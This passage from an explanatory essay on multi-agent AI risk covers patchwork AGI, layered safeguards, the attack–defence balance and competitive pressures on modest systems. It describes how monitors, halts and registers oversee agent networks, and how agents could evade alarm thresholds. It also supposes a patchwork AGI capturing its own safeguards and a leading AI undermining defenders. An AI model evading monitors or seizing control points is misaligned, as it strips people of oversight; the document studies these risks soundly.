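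As more agents join, the network could become able to do nearly any task. This might happen slowly, or suddenly if somebody introduces a better program for distributing tasks. It might even happen without a coordinator, if agents buy skills from one another. The network could also hire people for narrow jobs while setting the objectives itself. Tomašev and colleagues expect the pace to depend on the cost of connecting agents. If that cost falls close to zero, the network could grow faster than the institutions meant to keep it safe.

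The hypothesis depends on groups having abilities their members lack. In the experiments described earlier, working in teams greatly improved agents' performance on financial analysis but worsened it on step-by-step planning. A patchwork may therefore be strong at some kinds of work and poor at others for a long time. Still, the hypothesis exposes a gap in the proposal for many modest agents, because limiting each agent does not limit the group. Every member could pass its own safety test while the network acquired an ability that nobody had tested.

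It might also be hard to tell when this had happened, since no developer would announce a release. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do but their individual members can't, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. They also propose four layers of safeguards.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
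| Market design | Set the rules under which agents deal with each other | Controlled connections to the outside world, registered identities, automatic halts, deposits that an agent loses for misconduct |
| Baseline agent safety | Keep unreliable agents out | Resistance to manipulation, a dependable off switch, a separate enclosure for each agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Find problems that nobody anticipated | Independent human overseers, simulated attacks, tools for tracing the cause of a failure |
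| Regulation | Provide authority from outside the market | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international standards |

Under one proposed measure, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a fee that rises with the similarity between its entries and existing ones, because near-duplicates make every other agent's searches slower and less accurate. Under another, monitors would keep their alarm thresholds secret and change them, because an agent could otherwise stay just below them.

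Tomašev and colleagues respond to the worry about patchwork AGI partly by arguing that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful model, because people can watch and regulate dealings between agents but can't easily read what goes on inside a model. In 2020, the researcher Richard Ngo took a similar view of AGIs made up of many interacting systems. He argued that the main reasons for expecting an AGI to be dangerous assume it has certain properties, such as strong agency, unlimited goals, workings that people can't interpret and an ability to improve itself. A collective might have these properties to a lesser degree, which should make it safer.

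One reader agreed with Ngo that restricting communication between agents might force them to send only what mattered most, which would help people interpret their messages, but objected that well-compressed messages look like random noise to anyone without the key to decode them. The same reader doubted that counting agents means much, and suggested treating two groups of computers as parts of one system unless each would still pursue its own goals if every cable between them were cut. Another reader thought that most kinds of AGI were probably unsafe and that making one less agentic would not change this. Ngo replied that such a bold claim needed much more thorough support.

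Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge two weak points in the four layers. First, the layers together give strong protection only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. The scheme uses AI judges to decide whether agents have met their contracts, and if the judges share blind spots with the agents, one trick could get through more than one layer. Second, a register, a halt button and a set of overseers form a centre of power. Whoever captured it, whether a group of people or the patchwork AGI itself, could switch off the safeguards or use them as weapons, leaving Naam's supporters with the concentration of power they had hoped to avoid.

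### Whether modest systems can hold off a stronger one

In the 2022 exchange about collusion, Yudkowsky asked what anyone could do with weak systems, even ones that didn't collude, to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later.

Drexler called this the key question and outlined an answer. Systems with focused abilities can excel at engineering design, planning and simulated attacks, even when each task has a fixed limit on time and resources. People could use them to develop and install defences before dangerous systems exist. By moving first, the defenders could gather large physical resources and keep potential attackers from getting them. Stronger systems could then plan freely, "but with limited effect".

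Yudkowsky used "weak" to mean limited in intelligence, while Drexler used it for systems limited only in task, time and resources. Drexler's answer therefore defends a population of narrow but highly capable systems. It gives much less support to keeping every system less intelligent than developers could make it.

It also assumes that the defenders will build their systems first. Another participant liked the plan but expected less careful researchers to build a general system long before anyone had assembled the right specialists, a task that might take a hundred times the resources. In a discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, one commenter saw the same problem with tools meant to protect people from an AI's persuasion. The commenter argued that, in a scenario of very fast progress, nobody would be able to build the tools until 2028, and by then the leading AI might already be undermining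 the people trying to build them.

Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year unless developers slow down. Christiano was speaking in November 2026 as a private citizen, though he had recently joined OpenAI's board. He wants laboratories to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

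*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) doubts that there will be a separate period for preparation. Because there are many developers in many countries, it expects no buffer between the first expert AI scientist and the wide use of AI agents in high-stakes settings. This is a problem for a plan that requires finished defences. However, if progress is continuous, defenders will also have systems close to the attackers' best at every stage, which would make the sudden gap that Yudkowsky feared less likely.

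The balance between attack and defence may differ between physical and digital threats. Another participant in the 2022 discussion argued that even a superintelligence would need many intermediate experiments and a lot of labour, probably by robots, to develop new physical technology. Defenders face the same delays, but they can use laboratories and factories openly, while an attacker has to hide.

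Software attacks have no such delay, and they also benefit from what *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* calls the "many-to-one" problem. A defender has to secure every weak point because an attacker needs only one. If a network has 100 entry points and each has an independent 99% chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%. To raise that to 99%, the defender has to cut each entry point's chance of failure to about one in ten thousand.

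Naam believes that broad access to AI is the best way to help defenders, because it lets people secure their own sites. Many modest agents could help to check many entry points. But ekr (2026) judges in *AI Security Policy*, a working draft from July, that AI currently favours attackers in software security and may do so for some time. ekr still supports a form of plurality, calling for trusted developers to offer both hosted and open-weight models so that users don't have to depend on suppliers who might tamper with the models.

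Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks defence requires more capable AI than Drexler does. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he says protecting infrastructure and stopping rogue agents in real time will need powerful, aligned AI. He calls this the best argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly, but warns against using it to excuse recklessness. His employer sells such models, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but his reasoning matches the first row of the earlier table. Having many AI systems adds little safety if none of them can contain the strongest one.

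### Failures that need more than one system

Even if no system dominates, a population of AI systems can do harm that none of its members would do alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to work together. They conflict when their different goals lead to an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached.

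An experiment in the report shows how easily agents miscoordinate. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right to let an ambulance pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Either rule works if everybody follows it. When the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

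Hammond and colleagues expect communication to solve many of these problems, since one agent can announce what it will do and the others can adapt. Some decisions, such as those made while driving, leave no time for this. One dominant system would still have some of these problems, because it would probably run as many instances at once, but it would be easier to give them all the same rules.

Conflict is harder to fix, because better agents don't remove the reason for it. An agent that faithfully serves its owner will compete with other agents when their owners' interests conflict. Suppose five agents fish for different owners in a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the stock doubles each month up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 remain, and the lake refills every time. If each tries to take 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tonnes and the third with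 only 40, which the agents catch completely. Each agent has then caught 32 tonnes in three months instead of 30, but there are no fish left for later months.

Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Piatti and colleagues that tested 15 language models on shared-resource problems involving fishing, grazing and pollution. Even with the best models, the resource survived only 54% of the time. Hammond and colleagues also describe a study by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight imaginary nations. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even from a neutral start. These were simulations with no lives at stake, and the models are now old. Hammond and colleagues note that AI could also reduce conflict by finding compromises, monitoring agreements and weighing more outcomes than human officials can.

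Errors can also spread through a network. Suppose each mistaken output leads other agents to make 0.5 further mistakes on average. One mistake then becomes two in total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). At an average of 0.9 it becomes ten, and at 0.99 a hundred. Above one, the mistakes can keep multiplying until something stops them. Connecting agents more closely raises this average, even if no individual agent gets worse.

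Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic halts for such cascades, modelled on those in financial markets. A monitor that detected a sudden rise in transactions could first charge the agents more or limit their speed, and pause the whole market only if that failed. A tiny tax on every interaction would also discourage agents from flooding each other with requests. These measures need a shared operator, which agents on the open internet lack and rival governments may reject.

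### Who would choose the modest system?

All this assumes that enough people want to use modest systems for many of them to exist. A company that earns more with a stronger system has little reason to accept a weaker one, and may lose customers to a rival if it does.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that the market will favour many specialised agents over one system that does everything, because a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks and businesses often choose cheaper models that are good enough. They give no figures for how often businesses do this, but the incentive is clear.

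The same incentive favours stronger systems where mistakes are expensive. Suppose a cheap agent costs $1 per task and succeeds 90% of the time, while a strong one costs $10 and succeeds 99% of the time. If each failure costs the company $20, the average total cost per task is $3 with the cheap agent and $10.20 with the strong one. Once a failure costs more than $100, the strong agent is cheaper overall. Without intervention, buyers would use modest agents to sort receipts and the most capable systems to run power grids, trade securities and plan military operations, where a dangerous system could do the most damage.

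Safety measures can put an agent at a disadvantage too. Checks use computing power and take time, so a careful agent may be slower and more expensive than a careless one that looks just as good to the buyer. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act and adapt independently to have an advantage over systems that wait for human approval. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, asks whether good values might be at an inherent disadvantage in the long run against what he calls "locust-like" ones. Millidge sees benefits in a plural world but lists the gradual erosion of values through competition among its risks.

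Governments and insurers could change these incentives. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let an agent charge a higher price, and insurance premiums that rise with the risk. If a company had to pay for all the harm its agents caused, a careless agent would no longer be cheaper than a careful one. Insurers would need to estimate the risk in advance, which Tomašev and colleagues admit is not always possible for complex tasks.

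Certificates and premiums make careful agents more attractive, but they don't stop anyone from using a stronger system where it gives them an advantage. Preventing that would require a limit on ability, like the one Altman and Brockman hope laboratories will agree on. Each laboratory would gain by exceeding the limit while the others kept to it, like the agent that takes 12 tonnes of fish instead of 10. The agreement would therefore need someone who could detect and penalise breaches in every country where such systems can be built.
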